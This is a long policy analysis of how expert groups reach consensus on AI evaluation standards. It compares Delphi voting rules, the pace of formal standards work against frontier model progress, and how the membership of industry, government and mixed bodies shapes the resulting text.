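The method has no fixed threshold for consensus. Khodyakov and colleagues give the example of 75% of responses above 7 on a nine-point scale. The clause fails that test because only four of the nine ratings (44%) are above 7, and counting the 7s raises support only to 67%. It would pass if the organisers had instead required 60% of the panel to give a 7 or higher. Organisers should therefore announce the threshold before they see any answers. Their choice of summary also affects how the result looks. The average rating of 6.1 suggests mild approval, but nobody on the panel gave a 4, 5 or 6.

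Another round could change the result. If one objector moved to 7, seven of the nine members (78%) would support the clause. The objector might have found the other members' reasons convincing, or might have wanted to finish. Khodyakov and colleagues say that two or three rounds are generally enough, and that more can make people leave or produce a "forced consensus". In the worst case, all three objectors would leave and the organisers would report unanimous support from the remaining six. A consensus figure therefore means little unless the organisers also report how many people left.

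Some versions of Delphi do not aim for agreement. In a policy Delphi, the organizers recruit people, sometimes as many as 50, with different and even extreme views to explore possible policies and their consequences. A dissensus Delphi is used to find the points on which people disagree. Either would suit a working group that is still separating settled questions from open ones, because failing to reach a percentage threshold shows that members disagree but not what they disagree about.

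### The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method

The RAND/UCLA method is a modified Delphi that settles many of these choices in advance. Medical researchers use it to judge whether a treatment is appropriate for a particular type of patient. A panel of 9 to 18 experts reads a review of the evidence and rates each case from 1 to 9. The panel then meets to discuss the ratings, with a moderator who does not push them to agree, and rates the cases again.

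The researchers classify a treatment by the panel's median rating. If the panel does not disagree, they call the treatment "appropriate" when the median is between 7 and 9 and "inappropriate" when it is between 1 and 3. They call it "uncertain" in all other cases, including when the panel disagrees. A standards group would have to adapt the method, but it could rate clauses in the same way and adopt only those classified as appropriate.

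*A conceptual framework and protocol for defining clinical decision support objectives* gives the most widely used test for disagreement. A panel of eight to ten people disagrees if at least three of them give ratings from 1 to 3 and at least three give ratings from 7 to 9. If three members of a nine-person panel rate a clause from 1 to 3 and the other six rate it from 7 to 9, the panel disagrees, even if the median is 7. The clause is then uncertain, and the group would leave it out. If a member who rated it 3 had rated it 4, the panel would no longer count as disagreeing, and the clause would pass.

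Researchers at the Carlos III Health Institute in Madrid later developed a different test, which works for panels of any size. It measures the spread of the middle ratings and compares it with a limit that rises as the ratings lean towards either end of the scale:

- The 30th percentile of the nine ratings is 4.6 and the 70th is 8, so the spread is 3.4.
- The midpoint of that range is 6.3, which is 1.3 away from the centre of the scale at 5.
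- The limit is 2.35 + (1.5 × 1.3) = 4.3.

A spread of 3.4 is below the limit, so by this test the panel does not disagree, and the clause passes with its median of 7. Both tests are defensible. Under the usual test, three firm opponents out of nine are enough to show a split, while under the later test a two-thirds majority at one end counts as a clear leaning. Khodyakov and colleagues list this sensitivity to the choice of statistic as a general limitation of Delphi studies.

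The discussion between the rounds may be more useful to a standards group than either test. Panellists sometimes give different ratings because they are picturing different patients, and the moderator can then split the case into two. The nine members may likewise disagree because the objectors are picturing a test with five long tasks and the supporters are picturing an exam with 1,000 questions. If so, the group might agree almost unanimously on a separate clause for each.

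### What agreement can show

Pooling judgements works because individual errors partly cancel out. Suppose nine experts each estimate how often a model will succeed at a task, and each expert's error has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the error of the average has a standard deviation of 10 divided by the square root of 9, or 3.3 points.

Experts who have read the same papers and use the same tools tend to make similar errors. If each estimate has a standard deviation of σ and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, the average of n estimates has a standard deviation of σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n]. With a σ of 10 points and a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 7.5 points for the average of nine experts, and adding more experts cannot bring it below 7.1. Averaging does not reduce an error that everyone makes to the same extent.

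AI evaluators could easily share an error of this kind. For example, if nine evaluators all applied the usual cap on an agent's computing, they could agree perfectly about a model and all miss what it could do with more computing.

Later rounds of a Delphi study also add less evidence than they seem to. The organisers show everyone the same summary to prompt them to reconsider, so the final ratings are no longer independent. The first round is better evidence of how many experts reached a view by themselves. Khodyakov and colleagues note that critics have found Delphi results hard to replicate and sensitive to who is on the panel. Olaf Helmer, one of the method's creators, recommended people with broad expertise over "extreme specialists".

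Even a well-chosen group may agree only that a text is acceptable. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) defines scientific consensus as general agreement among experts, based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. Consensus on a standard requires much less. Members might accept the confidence interval clause because studies show that it improves decisions, because it takes little work to follow, or because their organisations already comply, and the vote would be the same in each case.

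### Does consensus weaken the text?

A common worry is that a group can only agree on what its members already do. In the ISO/IEC ballot, the six supporters need to win over just one objector, because a seven-to-two vote would be only 22% negative. The obvious member to persuade is the one who gave the clause a 3. To do so, the drafters could exempt tests with very few tasks, which might improve the clause, or weaken "shall" to "should".

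Supporters of a strict rule can also threaten to vote no if the drafters weaken it. But their threat is less convincing, because a failed draft usually leaves everyone free to carry on as before, which is what the opponents wanted. The pressure on drafters is therefore mostly to match existing practice. A text that records existing practice can still help newcomers, but it will not change what established developers do.

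In December 2024, Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation held a workshop in Singapore to develop international consensus on safety testing. More than 20 specialists from over six countries attended. The organisers' summary, which participants did not have to endorse in full, supports a shared research agenda and jointly developed sets of tests, but suggests that formal testing standards "may be premature". It also describes consensus as elusive on how to handle models' knowledge of biology, which can be used for both medicine and weapons. This caution may have been sensible, because a standard written too early can lock in a poor method, but it shows how quickly agreement becomes less specific when a group avoids the questions that divide it.

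A group can record its disagreements, as the International Network did by publishing its open questions. Bommasani describes a more elaborate process at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors try to reach agreement through discussion rather than voting. When they cannot agree, they express their uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods. They can also describe alternative interpretations and attach dissenting comments. He thinks the NeurIPS conference should try something similar for AI policy, which in his view had no established process for forming scientific consensus.

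This preserves dissent without giving anyone a veto. ISO and IEC keep a record of opposition too, but in minutes and reports that circulate among the national bodies, where a company that buys the finished standard is unlikely to see them. A list of open questions is easier to find, although it may not show how many members held each view or whether someone kept a question open because the answer would be expensive. The nine members could be more informative by printing a short note beside the clause:

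> Six of the nine members supported this requirement. Three opposed it because they considered the intervals from very short tests too wide to be useful.

A regulator would learn more from this note than from a weaker clause that all nine members had accepted.

### An unofficial dialogue on testing military AI

Consensus is harder still when the experts come from rival military powers. In December 2024, after nearly two years of discussion and revision, a group of American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed a white paper on how to test weapons and related military systems that rely heavily on AI. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, summarises the result.

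The group met in a "track 2" dialogue, an unofficial format in which participants do not negotiate on behalf of their governments. Earlier meetings had included American, Chinese and international delegations, the last with members from Europe, Asia, Russia and elsewhere. The participants included academics and former officials with backgrounds in the armed forces, diplomacy, intelligence, law, business and computer science. The purpose was to find out whether such a group could agree on testing practices at all. CNAS does not describe a voting threshold or any other decision rule, so outsiders cannot tell whether "consensus" meant unanimity or only that nobody kept objecting.

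The experts agreed on 22 model practices. Many are ordinary good engineering, such as planning tests from the start of a project, testing the whole system as well as its parts, and continuing to test after deployment. Others are more specific to the military. Test plans should identify errors that could be catastrophic, especially in strategic command and control systems, and testers should be able to evaluate whether a system complies with international humanitarian law. The group also recommended that states follow the precautionary principle until they have more experience with military AI.

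The wording is weaker on politically harder questions. The only practice that uses "must" requires test data from conditions as close as possible to real operations. Almost all the others use "should". Under three, governments would only "consider" a question: what role the United Nations should have, whether to set standards for investigating serious incidents, and which practices could become part of a binding agreement. As CNAS summarises them, none of the practices sets a score or error rate that a weapon would have to meet.

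Agreement between American and Chinese experts is still better evidence than agreement among colleagues at one institution, because the two groups are less likely to share every assumption. It shows that experts from rival countries can agree on how to test AI systems without first agreeing on how to use them. Their governments might not accept the same text, though, because the talks were unofficial and committed neither government.

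CNAS names no government or armed force that has adopted the practices, but it published its summary the month the group finished, too early to record later adoption. One of the practices is for states to publish aspects of how they test military AI. If governments did so, outsiders could compare those procedures with the other 21 practices and begin to judge whether the dialogue had any effect.

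## Why do standards take so long, and can they keep up with frontier models?

A formal international standard can take three years to write. Comment rounds and volunteers' limited time account for much of this, and disputes about who benefits from the standard can add months. Frontier models improve so quickly that parts of a standard may be out of date when it is published.

### Ballots and volunteers

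An older ISO planner gives committees a default track of three years and an accelerated track of two. Training material from Standards Norway shows a default track of up to 36 months and a shortest track of nine. According to another ISO planner, the time is counted from when ISO approves the project, so these figures exclude the time it takes to propose one.

Part of the time it takes to develop a standard is fixed. On the default path, the committee ballot lasts eight weeks, translation takes another eight, and the enquiry lasts 12. The total is 28 weeks, or 36 if the committee adds a final vote. Drafting, answering comments and preparing the text for publication take the remaining two years or more.

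The nine-month path leaves almost no time for drafting. The committee can skip its own ballot, but translation and the enquiry still take 20 weeks, and ISO's planner allows about 16 more for proofs and publication. A project can move that fast only if somebody brings a nearly finished text, which is what NIST hopes to do with its zero drafts.

Most of the people who write standards also have other jobs. ISO's guidance for project managers describes them as voluntary experts for whom time and money are a challenge. Every new draft gives them more to read, discuss with colleagues at home and comment on. The shortage of time is probably worse for frontier AI, because the few people who know how to test the newest models are also busy testing them.

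### Conflict over who gains

Conflict within a committee can delay a standard regardless of workload. The economist Timothy Simcoe tried to measure how much it does so in a study of the IETF, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012. His manuscript, *Standard Setting Committees* (2010), begins with a model of bargaining.

In an imaginary committee, each member sponsors a different design, and only one can become the standard. Between meetings the members improve their designs, with varying luck. At each meeting, the member with the best design proposes adopting it, possibly with concessions such as a technical compromise or a cheap patent licence. If everyone accepts, the committee's work is finished. Otherwise they all bear the burden of another round.

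Everybody benefits from a better design, so some delay is worthwhile even for a committee without conflict. But the member whose design is chosen also benefits privately, because it can collect royalties or avoid redesigning its products. A member who is about to lose may therefore hold out for another chance to win. The winner can overcome this opposition by making concessions, if they are easy to make. In Simcoe's model, the search for agreement takes too long only when winning brings private benefits and concessions are hard to make.

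Suppose two firms know that the next meeting will be the last, and that their designs will not improve before then. The standard is worth 10 to the firm whose design wins and 6 to the other. Each firm has an even chance of winning at the next meeting, and attending costs 1. A firm that waits can expect 8 − 1 = 7. Accepting the other firm's design today yields only 6, so a firm will settle only if it also gets a concession worth at least 1.

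If a concession worth 1 to the other firm also costs the winner 1, the winner keeps 9 and they have a deal. If that concession costs the winner 4, the winner keeps only 6. It expects 7 from waiting, so the firms meet again, which costs them 2 in total and doesn't improve the standard.

Simcoe tested the model on 2,601 drafts from 249 IETF working groups, submitted between 1993 and 2003. The internet became a commercial network in those years, and the private sector's share of IETF participants rose from about half to over 80%. For each group, he calculated what he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of organisations on its mailing list that had commercial addresses.

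Commercial groups might also have harder technical problems than academic groups, so simply comparing the two could mislead. To account for this, Simcoe also used the informational and experimental documents that IETF working groups publish, which go through the same review as standards but do not receive the IETF's endorsement. Companies have little reason to fight over these documents, so they show how long the routine work takes.

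Standards took an average of 774 days from first draft to final revision, while unendorsed documents took 595. Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation widened the gap by 7.8 days. Participation rose by 30 points over the period, which implies that the gap grew by 234 days, or nearly eight months. Standards with academic or non-profit authors took three to six months longer still, perhaps because those authors had less to offer in a bargain.

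The size of the effect depends on the method. It fell to 5.4 days per point when Simcoe compared documents from the same working group. It rose to 12.3, with a wide margin of error, when he corrected for the possibility that authors had moved controversial drafts to the unendorsed track. Unendorsed documents also took 31 days longer each year over the decade, compared with 49 for standards, so conflict was not the only cause of the slowdown.

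Companies care a great deal about which protocols become IETF standards, because equipment that ignores an internet protocol may not connect to anything. But a developer can ignore a voluntary AI safety standard and still sell its model, so there should be less conflict over a safety text while it is only advice, and more once a law gives it legal weight. Even without much conflict, the unendorsed documents took more than a year and a half.

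### The European AI standards

In 2023, the European Commission asked CEN-CENELEC for harmonised standards to support the AI Act. Euronews (2025) reported that the original deadline was August 2025 and that the work would slip into 2026. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding duties in the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the published standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

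Adam Leon Smith, who chairs an AI standards group called the AIQI Consortium, attributes the delay to the standards' complexity, the standards organisations' limited resources and an already tight timetable. The committee, JTC 21, is also one of the largest and most diverse Europe has had, and the Act contains requirements that no existing international standard covers. In a later post, Smith adds that the hundreds of experts involved argued heatedly about working methods, governance and who could take part.

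In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that the boards also cut the number of stages before publication. Several members of JTC 21 warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

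The new target was also uncertain. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* gives April 2027 as the expected date for several of the standards and reports that the Commission was drafting guidelines in case the standards came too late.

Lawmakers eventually moved the legal deadline. The duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess whether to give someone a loan, were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start them only after the standards or other specifications were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems like the loan example, as the trade association Leaseurope explains. If the Commission decided that adequate tools existed earlier, companies would have had six months to comply, according to CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*.

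*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted on 8 July, set fixed dates instead. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, 16 months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Fixed dates are probably better for the committee, because under the November proposal a company could have delayed the duties by prolonging the argument over a standard.

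The regulation attributes the postponement partly to the late arrival of standards, but also to late alternative guidance and the slow creation of national authorities to supervise companies. It adds that keeping the old date would have raised costs significantly, but does not show how much each cause contributed. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the extra time is partly meant to give companies the standards before their duties begin, and notes that work on the standards continues.

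The high-risk duties are separate from the EU's rules for general-purpose models, whose Code of Practice was due within months. But JTC 21's experience is a warning for anyone hoping to turn frontier safety practice into harmonised standards. The committee had a formal request, a deadline and hundreds of experts, and it still missed the date the law was supposed to apply.

### Committee time and model time

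METR measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Recent growth has been faster. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates a doubling time of about four months for cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

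If a process lasts *m* months and task length doubles every *d* months, the length at the end is 2^(m/d) times the length at the start. The table applies this formula to several real timetables.

| Process | Length | Growth if task length doubles every seven months | Growth if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network's first guidance | 7 months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
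| ISO, shortest path | 9 months | 2.4 times | 4.8 times |
| ISO, accelerated track | 24 months | 11 times | 64 times |
| ISO, default track | 36 months | 35 times | 512 times |

A committee might start work when the best models can complete one-hour tasks. After 36 months at the slower rate, the best models would complete 35-hour tasks, or most of a working week. At the faster rate, they would complete 512-hour tasks, or nearly 13 weeks of full-time work.

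These are extrapolations, and nobody knows whether either rate will last three years. METR also considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything above 16 hours. But even the slower rate could affect how evaluators have to work. They can time people on a one-hour task by paying a few specialists for an afternoon. Timing them on a task of several weeks might cost more than the rest of the evaluation. A method standard written for short tasks would need new rules as well as harder questions.

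Benchmarks can become obsolete even faster. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) puts the best score at about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the leading models. Epoch had corrected the test and reduced it from 50 problems to 43 between the two scores, so they are not strictly comparable, but these changes hardly explain a rise of more than 90 points.

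Tier 4 lasted 14 months. A committee that began a standard on ISO's default track when Tier 4 launched would have until July 2028 to publish it. If the standard had used Tier 4 to measure mathematical ability, that measure would have stopped working 22 months before the deadline. Mathematics may be an extreme case, since software can check many answers automatically and developers can train models on similar problems. Some benchmarks last longer, but a committee cannot know in advance which ones will.

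### From a British code to a European standard

The UK's work on AI cyber security shows that a formal standard can be developed faster than JTC 21's have been. The standard began as guidelines that the National Cyber Security Centre published with the American agency CISA in November 2023. Britain's science and technology department, DSIT, used them to write a voluntary code, according to its *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*. On 15 May 2024, DSIT asked for comments, according to Whittaker's *Government Seeks Views on Cyber Security of AI*.

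This project was also late. The government had intended to send the revised code to ETSI in September 2024, according to techUK's *Government invites views on interventions to secure Artificial Intelligence*. It still had not done so when it published DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) on 31 January.

ETSI then worked quickly. It completed the technical specification TS 104 223 (*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models*, 2025) on 15 April 2025, less than 11 weeks after the code came out. A draft European Standard went to a combined public enquiry and vote that autumn, and ETSI adopted the final version, EN 304 223, on 8 December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. These dates come from ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025).

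The standard was adopted just under 19 months after the call for views and about 25 months after the original guidelines. In the meantime, developers could follow the guidelines from 2023, the code from January 2025 and the specification from April.

The drafters had several advantages. They gave ETSI a complete text that had already been through public comment. DSIT later reported that 80% of the 123 responses to the call for views supported the government's plan, and that support for each principle in the draft ranged from 83% to 90%. Cyber security is also an older field than frontier model testing, so the drafters could borrow much of their material from established practice.

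ETSI also kept the text general. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to end of life (ETSI, 2026). The ninth, "Conduct appropriate testing and evaluation", will not go out of date soon because "appropriate" can cover almost any future method. ETSI puts more of the detail in companion documents, including an implementation guide and a specification for assessing whether a system conforms.

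The standard covers the security of AI systems against attackers, not how to measure whether a model could escape its operators' control or help somebody build a weapon. A committee writing a standard for measuring those capabilities would have less established practice to borrow and probably more disagreement to settle, so 19 months is an optimistic estimate.

### Ways to keep a standard current

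One common proposal is to fix the method and let the test questions change. A group could require evaluators to report a confidence interval, keep some questions private and read a sample of transcripts, without naming any benchmark. Tier 4's saturation would not have affected those rules. The standard could also define when a test has expired. For example:

> The evaluator shall not use a test to compare leading models if two or more of them have scored above 90% on it. When replacing a test, the evaluator shall run at least three models on both the old and new versions.

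When a test's questions change, nobody can tell whether a lower score means a worse model or a harder test. Running the same models on both versions helps to separate the two. But somebody still has to pay for new questions, and as models improve, it gets harder to write problems that the best ones cannot solve. Methods can also go out of date, as the UK institute found with the usual caps on computing.

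Another option is to publish numbered versions. ETSI did this with its cyber security text, which went from version 1.1.1 to version 2.1.1 in eight months while becoming a European Standard. But two companies can then both claim to follow "the standard" and mean different editions. In ETSI's own documents, a reference to another ETSI document that gives a date or version applies only to that edition, and one that gives neither applies to the latest. Lawmakers who cite a standard face a similar choice between a fixed edition, which may be out of date, and the latest edition, which experts can change without asking the legislature.

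A review date would make it harder for a group to leave an old standard unrevised. A year is short for a committee, but in that time task length would grow by a factor of 3.3 if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of 8 if it doubles every four. So a group could also agree on events that trigger an early review, such as a test becoming saturated or a serious incident that the method should have predicted. Reviews take time from volunteers, who are often already drafting the next standard.

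Even a recently revised text can contain old material. ETSI's standard of December 2025 lists a 2022 draft of NIST's AI risk management framework directly above the final version from 2023. The list is only for information and the mistake does no harm, but no one removed the obsolete reference during the consultation, the technical specification or the European vote.

Committees can also publish something short of a full standard. ISO's specifications need less support than an International Standard, and Standards Norway also lists technical reports and workshop agreements as options. For frontier testing, publishing a specification is probably the most useful remedy, since a group can do so now and propose it as a full standard once evaluators have used it. Simcoe found that IETF groups similarly published ideas as experimental documents when the ideas were too preliminary or controversial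 to endorse. These documents have less authority, though, and would not give a company the legal presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

Finally, a committee may move faster by involving fewer people, as CEN-CENELEC tried to do with its small drafting group. But the people left out can still object in the later vote or refuse to use the standard. Simcoe concludes that speed may be incompatible with open participation, consensus decisions and companies' wish to keep a private stake in the technology.

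### When waiting is worthwhile

A hasty standard can lock in a bad measure. Once the standard is final, developers build internal processes around it, certifiers train their staff to check it, and customers write it into contracts. They all then have reason to resist changes, even if researchers have found a better test. A company can also use a good result on the approved measure to dismiss evidence of danger from other tests.

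Suppose a group had set a standard in the summer of 2025 that let evaluators skip further tests on any model that scored below 10% on a certain exam. If the approved method gave models too little computing power, a dangerous model might score 8% and avoid those tests. Without the standard, a careful evaluator might have noticed the problem and kept testing. The group would have done better to publish the exam as an optional tool and leave out the threshold until it had more evidence.

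Simcoe's research gives this argument some support. In his model, a committee that waits for a better design can be acting efficiently. In earlier drafts of his paper, he also found that later documents cited IETF standards more often if those standards had taken longer to develop, but he found no such pattern for unendorsed documents. He warns that important standards may simply attract both more citations and more arguments.

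A delay in writing a standard is useful only if the group learns something from it. Members who test a draft method on two new models between comment rounds may find that it fails on long tasks, which is worth a few months. They learn much less if the delay comes from two companies disagreeing about whose existing procedure the draft should follow. Outsiders can't tell these delays apart unless the committees publish their trial results and the objections holding up the text.

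## Who sits in the group, and how does membership shape the text?

A small group of like-minded specialists can usually finish a text sooner than a large committee, but people outside the group have less reason to accept it. The 2024 policy brief *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* describes this as a trade-off between three qualities. Responsiveness is the ability to write and revise standards at the pace of AI development. Legitimacy depends on whether a broad range of interested parties took part, whether the process avoided capture by industry, and whether the relevant countries endorse the result. Expertise is the technical knowledge drafters need to write rules that are feasible and specific enough to check.

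### How good are the 2024 ratings?

The brief rates three groups of countries on these qualities:

| Membership | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, including the US, the UK, Japan and the EU | High | Low | High |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High |
| The members of SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI | Low | High | Low |

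It gives reasons for its ratings but no scoring method or data, and some of the reasons do not support the rating beside them.

Of the brief's ratings, those for responsiveness best match later events. The brief rates SC 42 lower because ISO's process is slow and committees typically revise a standard only every five years. The International Network, most of whose members are also in the first group, took about seven months to produce its first guidance, while a standard on ISO's default track can take up to 36 months. But the Network was quick partly because it left out the hardest questions. The brief suggested that the first group could agree on safety thresholds for frontier models, and the Network's guidance does not even cover how to interpret a test result.

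The legitimacy ratings are harder to defend. The first group gets "Low", and the brief warns that other countries, especially China, might reject its standards as illegitimate and that the traditional standards bodies might object. But the brief also says that the group's exclusivity "might slightly decrease" its legitimacy, and that the institutes' ability to bring people together might increase it in allied countries, which sounds closer to "Medium". The group with China gets "Medium", although the brief says its talks would probably be private and mostly exclude industry, civil society and poorer countries. The brief also suggests limiting this group to one American and one Chinese institute to keep it fast. A process with two participants would then count as more legitimate than one with 11. China's agreement may justify the higher rating, since a standard that China rejects would have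 little influence on Chinese developers, but the brief does not explain why this should outweigh the absence of almost everyone else.

SC 42's "Low" rating for expertise describes the national standards bodies, which are generalists. Those bodies vote on the text, but the experts they nominate draft it, so the rating fits the voters better than the drafters.

The definition of legitimacy is also a problem because it combines the range of countries with the range of interests. SC 42 had 39 participating members in August 2024. If every one of them sent an employee of a large technology company, the committee would still look globally inclusive. The brief warns that generalist bodies could fall back on industry's views and allow capture, but it does so under expertise and leaves the legitimacy rating at "High". Anyone judging a working group also needs to know whether its members work for developers,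 governments or neither.

### Industry alone

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose reports describe its members' shared practices. The Forum can draw on people who have tested models that nobody outside the companies has seen. But members choose what to share, and the reports are unlikely to include a practice that no member follows.

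The Forum's comments on NIST's testing outline reflect both its members' knowledge and their interests. The Forum asked for an appendix on general-purpose models, which shows that companies do not always push for a less detailed text. It also made a reasonable request for an explanation of marginal risk, but measuring risk that way could favour members whose competitors have released similar models.

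Three of the founders now want a body with a stronger role. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

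The Authority is best described as a plan. One news aggregator claims that it has already launched, but no reputable outlet had reported a launch by 4 December 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from later in the autumn, OpenAI still treats common standards as something that developers have to establish, and says it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards.

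The companies first sought a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李 gives the fullest account of the plan in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, written for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. 李 relays The Information's reporting that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

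The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how laboratories should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Its working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. Some members thought CAISSI, the testing centre inside NIST, lacked the resources to do enough.

The planned Authority is modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. But brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA by law, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The Authority would have no such supervisor, and its founders have not explained what would happen to a company that ignored its rules or left. Without legally required membership and federal supervision, it would be more like the Frontier Model Forum with a testing programme than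 like FINRA.

The Authority might still gain a government sponsor. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported in October that Jay Clayton, who leads the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation. Permission would, however, involve much less government oversight than supervision.

The choice of members would matter most when the Authority decides which models count as frontier models. According to 李, the Authority would write the standards and benchmarks that determine whose models need evaluation. The working group does not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round. If their models became capable enough, they could come under the rules later and would then face a threshold that their competitors had set. Some people in the industry fear that this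 would create a barrier to entry.

OpenAI has proposed basing capability thresholds on perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity may be a good choice, and OpenAI has published its own progress on it despite the commercial sensitivity. But a developer, unlike a university researcher in the same meeting, can calculate where its unreleased models would fall on a proposed scale before it argues for a threshold.

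### A government convener

NIST does not sell AI models. It can take advice from its consortium and from public comments while keeping control of a draft, so a company cannot secure a clause just by outnumbering everyone else. CAISSI should be able to supply the technical knowledge. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026), which uses the centre's previous name, says many people consider the centre's staff some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

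However, a government has its own interests. The U.S. Department of Commerce instructs the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by other countries, and to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. A foreign delegate could read the centre's drafts with these instructions in mind, even while admiring its science.

The centre's leadership also changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). In November the centre still had no permanent head.

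In June, officials told the government's AI-testing unit to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that this was a pause while the administration carried out an executive order of 2 June. *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) explains that the order requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models.

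The pause may not have covered everything. In August, the House Select Committee on the CCP's press release *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) cited reports that the centre had dropped findings on content manipulation from its latest work on Chinese models, which implies it was still releasing something. NIST also kept publishing guidance, including its documentation draft in July and the incident practices in October. But in November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

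Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help an attacker. But a working group needs test results to judge whether a proposed method works, and its members cannot check results they are not allowed to see. Senator Ted Budd made a similar point when he asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible, arguing that its research helps developers of models and benchmarks. The centre could publish its methods and their known weaknesses while keeping the vulnerabilities secret, much as the Canadian institute has proposed for evaluators in general.

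The Associated Press also reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, while others think closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money. The report relies on two anonymous former officials and gives no example of an altered finding, so it is evidence of a risk to the centre's independence but does not yet show interference with its results.

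The centre's small budget limits what it can contribute in any case. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 budget at about $15 million by including half of a two-year loan, and the British budget at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget between $80 million and $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times the staff.

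The difference may already affect how much each institute learns. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for three of their 2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The American testers may have found less, or the companies may not have published what they found. A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. This would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre, but would not oblige anyone to follow its advice.

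### A mixed taskforce

In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), Paskov, Berglund and colleagues proposed a permanent group to write evaluation standards for general-purpose AI in the EU. Its members would come from universities, civil society, auditing firms, regulators and governments, with the government experts serving in a personal capacity. They would update the standards about once a year, or sooner after a well-founded alert. They would also approve outside evaluators and audit evaluations carried out by developers and the EU's AI Office.

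Where the EU placed the group would determine whether industry could join. The AI Act created a Scientific Panel, whose members must be independent of industry, and an Advisory Forum, which can include industry experts. CEN, one of the European standards bodies, has a permanent seat on the Forum and could help pass the group's work to ISO. In either case, developers could give advice without being members.

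The proposal's best idea is to learn from developers without necessarily giving them a vote. Companies would promise to give the taskforce documents about their tests and access to their models, including versions without safety protections. Where access might expose trade secrets, the taskforce's experts could work in a secure room on the company's premises. A developer could then correct a factual mistake in a draft but could not block a clause on the grounds that it would be expensive to follow.

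The taskforce would also have conflicts of interest. Auditing firms could sit on the group that decides which auditing firms may work, and so help exclude a competitor. Regulators could help audit evaluations by the AI Office. Members would at least need to leave the room when the group discussed their own organisation or a direct rival.

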